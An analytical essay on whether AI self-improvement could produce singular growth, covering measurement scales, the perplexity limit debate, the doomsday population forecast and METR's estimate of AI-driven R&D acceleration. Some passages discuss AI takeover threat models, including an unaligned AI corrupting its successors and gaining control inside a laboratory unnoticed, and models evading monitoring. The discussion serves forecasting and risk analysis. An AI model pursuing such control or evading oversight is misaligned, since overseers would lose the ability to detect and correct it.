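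By the data-processing inequality, nothing a system computes from its data can contain more information about the outside world than the data does. For example, an AI can't deduce the side effects of a new drug from records that contain no evidence about them.

Under the theorem, a system can still make better use of the information it has. A large number determines its own factors, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. Much mathematical progress is of this kind, since the axioms already imply every theorem proved from them.

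A system may also need little real data from outside. Zenil and colleagues correct the claim that every generation needs some fixed share of real data. In their basic model, each generation mixes real data with its predecessor's output. If the share of real data is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the original error falls to 1% after 99 generations, although the last generation uses only 1% real data. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The error approaches zero only if the sum of the shares grows without limit. These figures ignore sampling noise. To control that noise, the samples must also grow fast enough as the share of real data falls.

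The correction can come from something other than data. In self-play, as with AlphaGo Zero, the rules of the game provide it. Proof checkers reject invalid proofs, and a timer shows whether a rewritten program runs faster. In each case the model can generate all the attempts, as long as something independent of it separates the good ones from the bad. Zenil and colleagues accept this, and object to self-imitation rather than to every kind of self-improvement. They describe recent leading systems, including Fable and Astra, as no longer purely statistical language models.

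The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that self-training works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and degrades where no such check exists. Some parts of AI research are easy to check, such as whether a change makes training faster. Whether a research problem is worth pursuing is much harder to check, and Chen and colleagues give this as one reason humans are still involved.

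In AI research, checking an idea often means training a model and measuring the result. A proof checker may need only seconds, but a full-scale test of a new training method can occupy a large share of a company's chips. A laboratory that overcomes the limits of self-generated data can therefore still be limited by the experiments it can run.

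## What the score measures and when it is decisive

A growth law describes how a measured quantity changes, so a different measure of the same progress can follow a different law. If capability A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same system has a growth exponent p of 1 when measured by A and 0 when measured by log A.

Chess players usually measure strength in Elo points, and a program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly on that scale. But every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so the program's odds grow exponentially, by a third each year. Ord explains that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and finds it unclear which measure describes progress better.

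Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who equates intelligence with how efficiently a system learns new skills, or capability per unit of input. If a system's capability score and its training computation both doubled every year, the score would grow exponentially, but the score per unit of computation would stay constant.

### What survives a change of scale

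Whether growth is singular depends less on the scale. Take the earlier example dA/dt = 0.5A^1.2, in which A becomes infinite in year 10. If B = ln A, the law becomes

dB/dt = 0.5e^(0.2B).

B also becomes infinite in year 10, because when a quantity grows past every finite level, its logarithm does too. Using the square of A as the measure would lower the exponent from 1.2 to 1.1, and using its square root would raise it to 1.4. In both cases the exponent stays above 1 and the date stays the same.

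Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does. Singular growth in one measure implies singular growth in every similar measure, at the same date. Super-exponential growth does not always carry over. If capability A grows at the rate A ln A, it grows doubly exponentially, but its logarithm grows only exponentially. A claim that progress is faster than exponential therefore means little without a stated scale.

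The result fails if one of the measures has a maximum. For example, on Chojecki's index, an agent with a constant κ of 0.01 rises from 0.60 to the maximum of 1 in 40 units of resources, without speeding up. On the surprisal scale, −ln(1 − C), the same agent's score starts at 0.9, reaches 3.0 after 35 units and 4.6 after 39, and goes to infinity at 40.

### When only the measure becomes infinite

Physicists call a singularity that comes from the choice of measure a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that his coordinates caused it. The singularity at the centre remains under any change of coordinates.

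Ord's example for AI is the mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system makes mistakes at random, at an average rate of 0.10 an hour, and its developers lower that rate by 0.01 every month.

| Month | Mean time between failures | Task length with a 50% chance of success | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 6.9 hours | 90.5% |
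| 5 | 20 hours | 13.9 hours | 95.1% |
| 9 | 100 hours | 69 hours | 99.0% |
| 9.9 | 1,000 hours | 693 hours | 99.9% |
| 10 | infinite | infinite | 100% |

The mean time between failures becomes infinite in month 10, when reliability reaches 100%. Few real systems are perfectly reliable, but perfect reliability is not paradoxical, so some measures of AI could actually become infinite in finite time.

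METR's time horizon resembles the third column. Ord writes that an AI with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. The horizon also measures task length rather than speed, so Ord doubts that lengthening it would shrink generation times towards zero.

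The same caution applies to effective computing power. In fields where no program can check the answers, progress might level off even if AI software became infinitely efficient.

### An exponent that depends on the zero point

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* makes a stronger claim than Ord. It states that replacing capability I with aI + b, where a is positive, changes neither the growth exponent nor whether capability becomes infinite. It defines the growth exponent as the elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to capability.

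The claim about infinity is correct, since I and aI + b become infinite together. The exponent, however, survives multiplication but not addition. If J = I + b, the exponent measured on the new scale is

p · J/(J − b).

Suppose p is 0.8, which rules out singular growth, and capability has reached 10. Adding 5 to every score raises the measured exponent to 1.2, which appears to be above the threshold. The discrepancy shrinks as capability rises, and the measured exponent is 0.804 at a level of 1,000, so the long-run behaviour doesn't change. But the paper proposes estimating the exponent from operators' records, which cover only the levels systems have already reached.

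The paper sets capability to 0 at a reference date. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the exponent is undefined on that date, and it is misleading soon after. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows by 50% a year, so its true exponent is 1. Subtracting 1 so that it starts at zero lowers the measured exponent to 0.33 after one year and 0.80 after four. Someone using the exponent as a safety test would be reassured by these low values, which mostly reflect the choice of zero.

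The paper also claims that rescaling the loss on each benchmark by any strictly increasing function leaves the exponent unchanged. But with a single benchmark, such a rescaling can turn A into ln A, which lowers the exponent of exponential growth from 1 to 0.

### The dispute over perplexity

The choice of scale became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported. Laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, whose *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

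A model that gave every correct next word, or fragment of a word, a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. Companies usually report its logarithm, called the pretraining loss because pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next fragment rose only from 37% to 47%. The size of a change in loss is therefore a poor guide to what new abilities a model will gain.

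Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the reply, adds that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

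Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Because each company measures loss on its own code, one company's figures can't be compared with another's.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, shares some of these concerns but still considers the measure highly useful, initially for tracking one company's models over time. He notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training stages after pretraining.

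This problem is more serious than the choice between Elo points and odds. Taking a logarithm changes the distances between systems but keeps their order. GPT-4.5 and o3 rank in opposite orders on loss and on Anthropic's index, so no change of scale can convert one measure into the other, and a growth law for loss alone can't predict the capability of finished models. Kaplan suggests also tracking finished models' capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The speed-up comes closest to measuring the feedback that the finite-time argument needs.

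### From a high score to a decisive lead

The argument's fourth premise is that the level a system reaches is decisive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination. The actor with this advantage need not be an AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses both takeover by AI and takeover by the people who control it.

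Whether a lead is decisive depends on how long the leader needs to turn it into control, and how long others need to catch up or stop the leader. If the leader needs two years to build factories and its rivals are one year behind, even a large technical lead may not be enough. A modest lead may be enough if the leader needs only one month and nobody else can respond in less than three.

A test score doesn't show either of these times. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. Understanding AI explains that scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Once several models are close to that limit, the test can't show which one is ahead or by how much.

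The same could happen on Chojecki's index. Suppose two agents both gain 0.02 a month and one is two months behind. When the leader reaches 0.95, its rival is at 0.91 and will reach 0.95 two months later. Both might then be superintelligent by Chojecki's standard without either having prevailed.

### What the level-5 gates test

Reaching level 5 does not show that an agent is close to prevailing over everyone. The agent must outperform expert teams in every family of tasks, but the required margin, such as two standard errors, establishes confidence that the agent leads, not that its lead is large. The standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the agent needs an average lead of 0.08 on 25 tasks, but only 0.004 on 10,000.

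The human experts work under the same constraints as the agent, including price caps. Testers may instead compare the agent with the best existing automated systems. Any number of rival AIs can reach level 5 at the same time if the comparison is with human experts. A pass against the best rival AI shows that the agent is ahead when both have equal resources, but the real rival might have ten times as many chips.

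Chojecki calls another gate "economic dominance". It is based on tasks completed per dollar, calculated by dividing tasks per hour by cost per hour. One agent that completes ten tasks an hour for $5 therefore scores the same as a million such agents. An agent could pass this gate while its owner controlled a negligible share of the economy.

None of the gates requires the agent to overcome an opponent who is trying to stop it. A system can also be dangerous without passing them. An AI that could break into almost any computer might have a decisive advantage even if poor scores on memory or planning kept it below level 4.

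### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues give another reason why a self-improving system might not become broadly powerful. They separate narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so an AI could keep getting better at improving its own algorithms without becoming much better at running a business.

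Broad capability also accelerates only if it keeps responding to more efficient algorithms. Suppose the feedback loops have a total strength of 1.06, as in the earlier example, so efficiency accelerates, but each 1% rise in efficiency makes broad capability 0.1% less responsive to further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this change in responsiveness a superelasticity, here −0.1, and add it to the strength of the loops. The total is 0.96, which is below 1, so the growth of broad capability slows. With each doubling of efficiency, the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 4%, while that of broad capability falls by almost 3%.

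A shortage of data about the wider world could produce this pattern, since computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Cunningham and colleagues call their division a strong simplification. They expect a narrow acceleration to extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding, and say it might eventually spread to the rest of the economy.

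This weakens the step from self-improvement to economic power, but other kinds of power also matter. If the narrow skills included finding flaws in software, a system might gain an advantage over its rivals before it had much effect on economic output.

### How speed could make a small lead decisive

Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. How much the gap widens depends on the growth law. In the table, the software efficiency A of two laboratories follows dA/dt = 0.5A^p from a starting level of 1, but one laboratory starts six months later. Each entry is the leader's software efficiency divided by the rival's.

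| Years since the leader started | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 7.6 |
| 9.9 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 7,776 |

With p = 1.2, a six-month lead is minor for most of the decade but enormous at the end. Faster exponential growth also increases the advantage from each month of lead, so a lead can matter even if growth is not singular.

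Prevailing over all rivals combined is harder than staying ahead of each one. If a laboratory has 10% of the world's computing power, its software must be nine times as efficient as everyone else's to match the AI labour of all the others combined. If software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, that requires a lead of almost two and a half years. If efficiency doubled every month, a lead of just over three months would be enough.

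The advantage could extend beyond AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If it took five years, a country one year ahead would lead its rivals by 20 years of progress at the earlier pace. In 1925 no military had radar, jet aircraft or nuclear weapons, but by 1945 militaries had used all three.

### Production, diffusion and opposition

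A laboratory that designs a new weapon or machine still has to build it, and faster software may not shorten the time that takes. The laboratory can still keep its lead. If a factory takes two years to build and the leader starts a year before anyone else, only the leader's factory will be running for a year. But the construction also gives others two years to notice and respond.

Even sole possession of a powerful technology may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not gain control over the Soviet Union. The example is only suggestive, because the United States had few bombs at first and chose not to use them against the Soviets.

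Rivals may also obtain the leader's methods. OpenAI expects advanced capabilities to spread beyond a few laboratories, with open models increasingly approaching today's frontier, though they may still trail the leading models of their time. Theft could close the gap faster, because a rival that copied the leader's software would erase any lead in efficiency, however large. It would still need the chips to run that software.

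Governments could cut off a laboratory's electricity or supply of chips, and weaker rivals could combine against it. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner would not be all-powerful. It would need experiments to learn about the world and might be unable to predict chaotic events or the behaviour of other agents. It could also lose an unbalanced game, just as a perfect chess player who starts without a queen will lose to a grandmaster.

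A lasting advantage also depends on where improvement stops. If every AI eventually reaches the same limit, latecomers can catch up. If the limit depends on the starting system or its training data, as Ord thinks possible, the leader might stay ahead permanently.

Opposition requires warning, which faster self-improvement could reduce. Larger jumps between models would give society less opportunity to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause. Ord also warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Such an AI might gain control from inside the leading laboratory before anyone, including its developers, knew there was something to oppose.

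## Whether measurements can reveal the growth law

A growth law applies to every level of capability, but measurements cover only the levels that systems have reached. Several laws can fit the same measurements and predict different growth beyond them, which statisticians call an identification problem. The problem is worst for claims about infinity, because these depend entirely on levels that no system has reached. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the law, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way. A claim about a fixed target requires less extrapolation, because only the levels up to the target matter, but it still depends on some levels beyond the data.

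### What three months of growth leave open

The table shows three ways to continue Ord's example, in which monthly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30%. It lists capability as a multiple of its starting level.

| How growth continues | Months 1 to 3 | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by ten points every month | 10%, 20%, 30% | 5.8 | 310 |
| Power law with p = 3.7 | 11%, 16%, 30% | infinite in month 4 | – |
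| Falls by ten points every month, then stops | 10%, 20%, 30% | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The first row is Ord's own continuation, which never becomes infinite. The power law fits the same three months to within four percentage points, a difference too small for most benchmarks to detect, but it becomes infinite just before the end of the fourth month. The first and third rows are identical until month 4.

Growth rates can rise without feedback. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate can rise simply because Anthropic makes up more of the total. If neither company changed its pace, combined growth would level off at about tenfold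 a year.

Ord still counts local measurements as evidence. If a 1% rise in capability speeds up progress by more than 1% over the observed range, an explosion becomes somewhat more likely. Knowing whether that response is strengthening and how far generation times can fall also helps. But near the borderline, small differences decide the outcome, and the measurements are too noisy to detect them. Most estimates of the returns to research are in this position, with ranges that span 1.

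### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

A forecast from 1960 shows what can happen when a singular law fits the data well. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, argued in the journal *Science* that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore become better at overcoming hazards, and grow faster. They assumed that

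dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k),

where N is world population and a₀ and k are constants. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

which becomes infinite at date t₀. They fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and obtained k = 0.99, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and t₀ = 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The growth exponent p was therefore about 2. The typical error was only 7%.

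The team also tested how the forecast would have performed in the past, and calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. Their own extrapolation went only 4% beyond the last data point in time. But the fitted population had doubled fewer than five times in two thousand years, and the forecast extended the law to infinitely many more doublings.

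The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than three decades, population was ahead of the forecast. Umpleby reported this in a 1987 note, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Population departed from the curve around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*.

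The formula's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate. The formula required the rate to keep rising, from 1.6% a year in 1965 to 1.9% in 1975 and 3% in 1994. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the late 1960s and fell below the formula's in the mid-1970s. By then, population was so far above the formula's prediction that it stayed above it for another two decades.

*End of the world in 2026?* criticises the formula for leaving out finite resources. That is a fair objection to the asymptote, which was impossible anyway because human generations cannot become arbitrarily short. But growth slowed mainly because people had fewer children, not because shortages killed them. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have about 2.3 today. The fitted law had no term for such a change, and the earlier data gave no basis for adding one.

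*End of the world in 2026?* notes that an asymptote around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well, so even the date was less certain than the original fit suggested. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population growth was exponential at first, gradually became super-exponential, and was hyperbolic only from about 1700, with an asymptote in 2030. A singular law can therefore fit centuries of growth well and still predict later growth incorrectly.

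### The curve in the *AI 2027* forecast

The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* raised a similar problem. It extrapolated METR's time horizon and gave substantial probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On such a curve, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times as long as the first doubling took.

The blogger titotal objected in 2025 that the result depended heavily on the shape of this curve. The table shows why by giving the months needed to reach a horizon of 20,000 hours (about ten years of full-time work) if the first doubling takes four and a half months.

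| Starting horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 | 73 |
| 15 seconds | 41 | 100 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45 | 234 |

Making the starting horizon sixty billion times shorter delays the first curve by only eight months. Its date depends almost entirely on the length of the first doubling and the assumed 10%, and hardly at all on how capable AI is now. The critique also argued that neither theory nor data favoured this curve over others, and that it fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly when extended backwards.

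The forecasters accepted some corrections but defended the upward bend. They argued that a superhuman AI would have an infinite horizon, and suggested that later doublings of the horizon may need fewer new skills. For example, a system that can do a month's work may need to learn little more to do two months' work. This is a reason to expect some acceleration, but it does not determine how much, and the forecast date depends on the amount.

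Later measurements showed faster growth, though not necessarily growth that keeps accelerating. *METR Time Horizons* reports growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Raising that share from small to large can speed up progress for a few years, but a company can't repeat the increase once the share is large.

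The forecasters' revised version, the AI Futures Model, links the time horizon to effective computing power. On release, it put the full automation of coding several years later than the original forecast had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The model has separate settings for hardware growth, AI's help with research, and whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. Separating these assumptions makes them easier to examine and change, but the data still do not determine how quickly later doublings get easier.

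### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The assumption about AI's help with research is now easier to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside measurement so far of how much AI speeds up a leading laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time assessors worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI.

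METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

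Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. That reading is much harder to defend when unreleased internal models are included.

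METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading of these figures, without AI the pace would still be about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

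Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public has to take that finding largely on trust.

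Small differences in the estimate matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold acceleration plausibly caused by AI. In August 2026 the company said publicly that it had not yet reached a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The index has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it cannot show whether the company is above or below 2.

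A one-year average also doesn't show how the pace changed during the year. The average would be about 1.9 times the old pace if the pace jumped to that level in October 2025 and stayed there, or if it grew exponentially over the year from 1 to 3.2 times the old pace. If each pattern continued, the following year would bring 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate in the first case and about six in the second.

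### How much faster researchers must have become

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues for taking the faster scenario seriously. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In Cotra's argument, effective computing power grows through better software and more training computation. If each used to supply half of the growth, and training computation keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast.

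Software research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and can substitute for each other moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 1), a threefold speed-up requires nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for four- to ninefold, then raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

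The agreement between the two figures is only weak support, since one is a self-report and the other depends on the assumed exponents. But the calculation is relevant to the dispute about bottlenecks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort. That would be too little to improve software two-and-a-half-fold unless experiments had also become more numerous or more informative. If METR is right about the acceleration and its cause, a bottleneck that tight is less likely.

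Cotra expects better AI to speed up researchers further, and calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation holds only if AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. If software used to supply half of the growth, doubling the pace once takes nine times the original labour, and doubling it again takes 49 times. For the second doubling, further gains in AI would therefore have to multiply labour more than fivefold, even if ideas got no harder to find.

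### The Epoch index

Public benchmarks provide a partial check on the evidence from inside Anthropic. Epoch AI tests for acceleration on several measures, including its own index and METR's time horizon. It takes the logarithm of the time horizon, so only growth faster than exponential counts as acceleration.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above what the earlier trend predicted. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra, so the gain was equal to about four months of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record about a week later, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's models. But a single jump, for example from larger training runs or a new training method, would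 also put two releases above the trend line.

### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam (2026), a technology writer, argues in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The piece was published less than six weeks before METR's assessment. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive AI figures translate into much smaller gains in progress, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially growing resources. Better AI might be needed just to stop progress from slowing down.

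Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's internal data are the strongest response, because they show that progress has sped up and that faster growth in training computation does not explain why. But the data do not show runaway acceleration, and they concern well-specified tasks, so Naam's point about the difficulty of real research stands.

The claim that the loop is too weak is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues' method, which compares gains on the Epoch index with gains in research effort, gives a rough check. On their main assumptions, the loop sustains itself if a gain of about 15 index points is enough to multiply research effort tenfold. At 14 points a year, the best models gained about 23 points between February 2025, when AI hardly helped Anthropic's engineers, and October 2026. If the pace nearly doubled in the last year, they gained about 36. Even if Cotra's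 tenfold speed-up is correct, it took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as many points as the threshold allows.

So Naam may well be right that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, but by this calculation the shortfall is well below five- to tenfold. With the higher estimate of efficiency growth, tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold is about 30 points, and the loop could be above or below it.

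A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress, as in Burtsev's smooth-scaling scenario. The loop's strength can also change. Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising, and an estimate from a period when people still directed the research may not apply once AI does all of it. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and calls for better data. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, takes no position on whether an explosion will happen. He doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because he expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most respects soon either way.

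### Telling a one-off speed-up from compounding

Annual gains on an index are a slow way to identify the growth law. Suppose the pace has already doubled to 28 points a year. In the second column below, the pace stays at 28, and in the third it keeps doubling every year.

| Months from now | Points gained, constant pace | Points gained, growing pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
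| 12 | 28.0 | 40.4 |

After three months, the difference is a fraction of a point, and after six it is still smaller than the jump between two recent record holders. As with world population, a change shows up sooner in the pace than in the level. But measuring the pace accurately requires more than occasional scores for finished models.

Records of individual rounds would help reveal the growth law. Two laboratories that used to gain seven points every six months might both now gain 28 points a year. One has cut its rounds to three months and still gains seven points in each. The other still takes six months but gains 14 points per round. The first laboratory's acceleration will end if its rounds can't get any shorter. The second has to keep finding larger improvements to keep accelerating. Compounding would mean that rounds keep getting shorter, or gains keep getting larger, over several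 rounds.

The records would also need to include what went into each round. If a laboratory doubled its gain by using four times as many AI researchers, it matters whether the resulting model can supply the still larger increase needed next time. If successive models sped up research twofold, then fourfold, then eightfold, that would suggest that it can, at least over that range, whereas speed-ups of twofold, threefold and then 3.3-fold would suggest that the effect is levelling off.

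More chips could produce either pattern even if the feedback didn't improve. METR's finding covers training computation, but laboratories also use chips to run experiments and AI researchers. OpenAI can't keep repeating its hundredfold increase in the share of research computing power that goes to coding by AI. To separate the effect of better AI from that of more hardware, a laboratory could give several generations of models the same research problem, chips and time, and compare the improvements they find. METR's NanoGPT experiment showed one generation of agents running out of ideas, so it doesn't provide this comparison.

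Such an experiment should start each generation from the best result of the one before, since a real research programme would have used up the easier improvements. It would also have to include the experiments needed to test new ideas, because they are one of the main suspected bottlenecks. Laboratories could run it now, and they already hold some of the other records. Anthropic gave METR internal measures of algorithmic progress and forecasts for a future model, then redacted the details from the published assessment.
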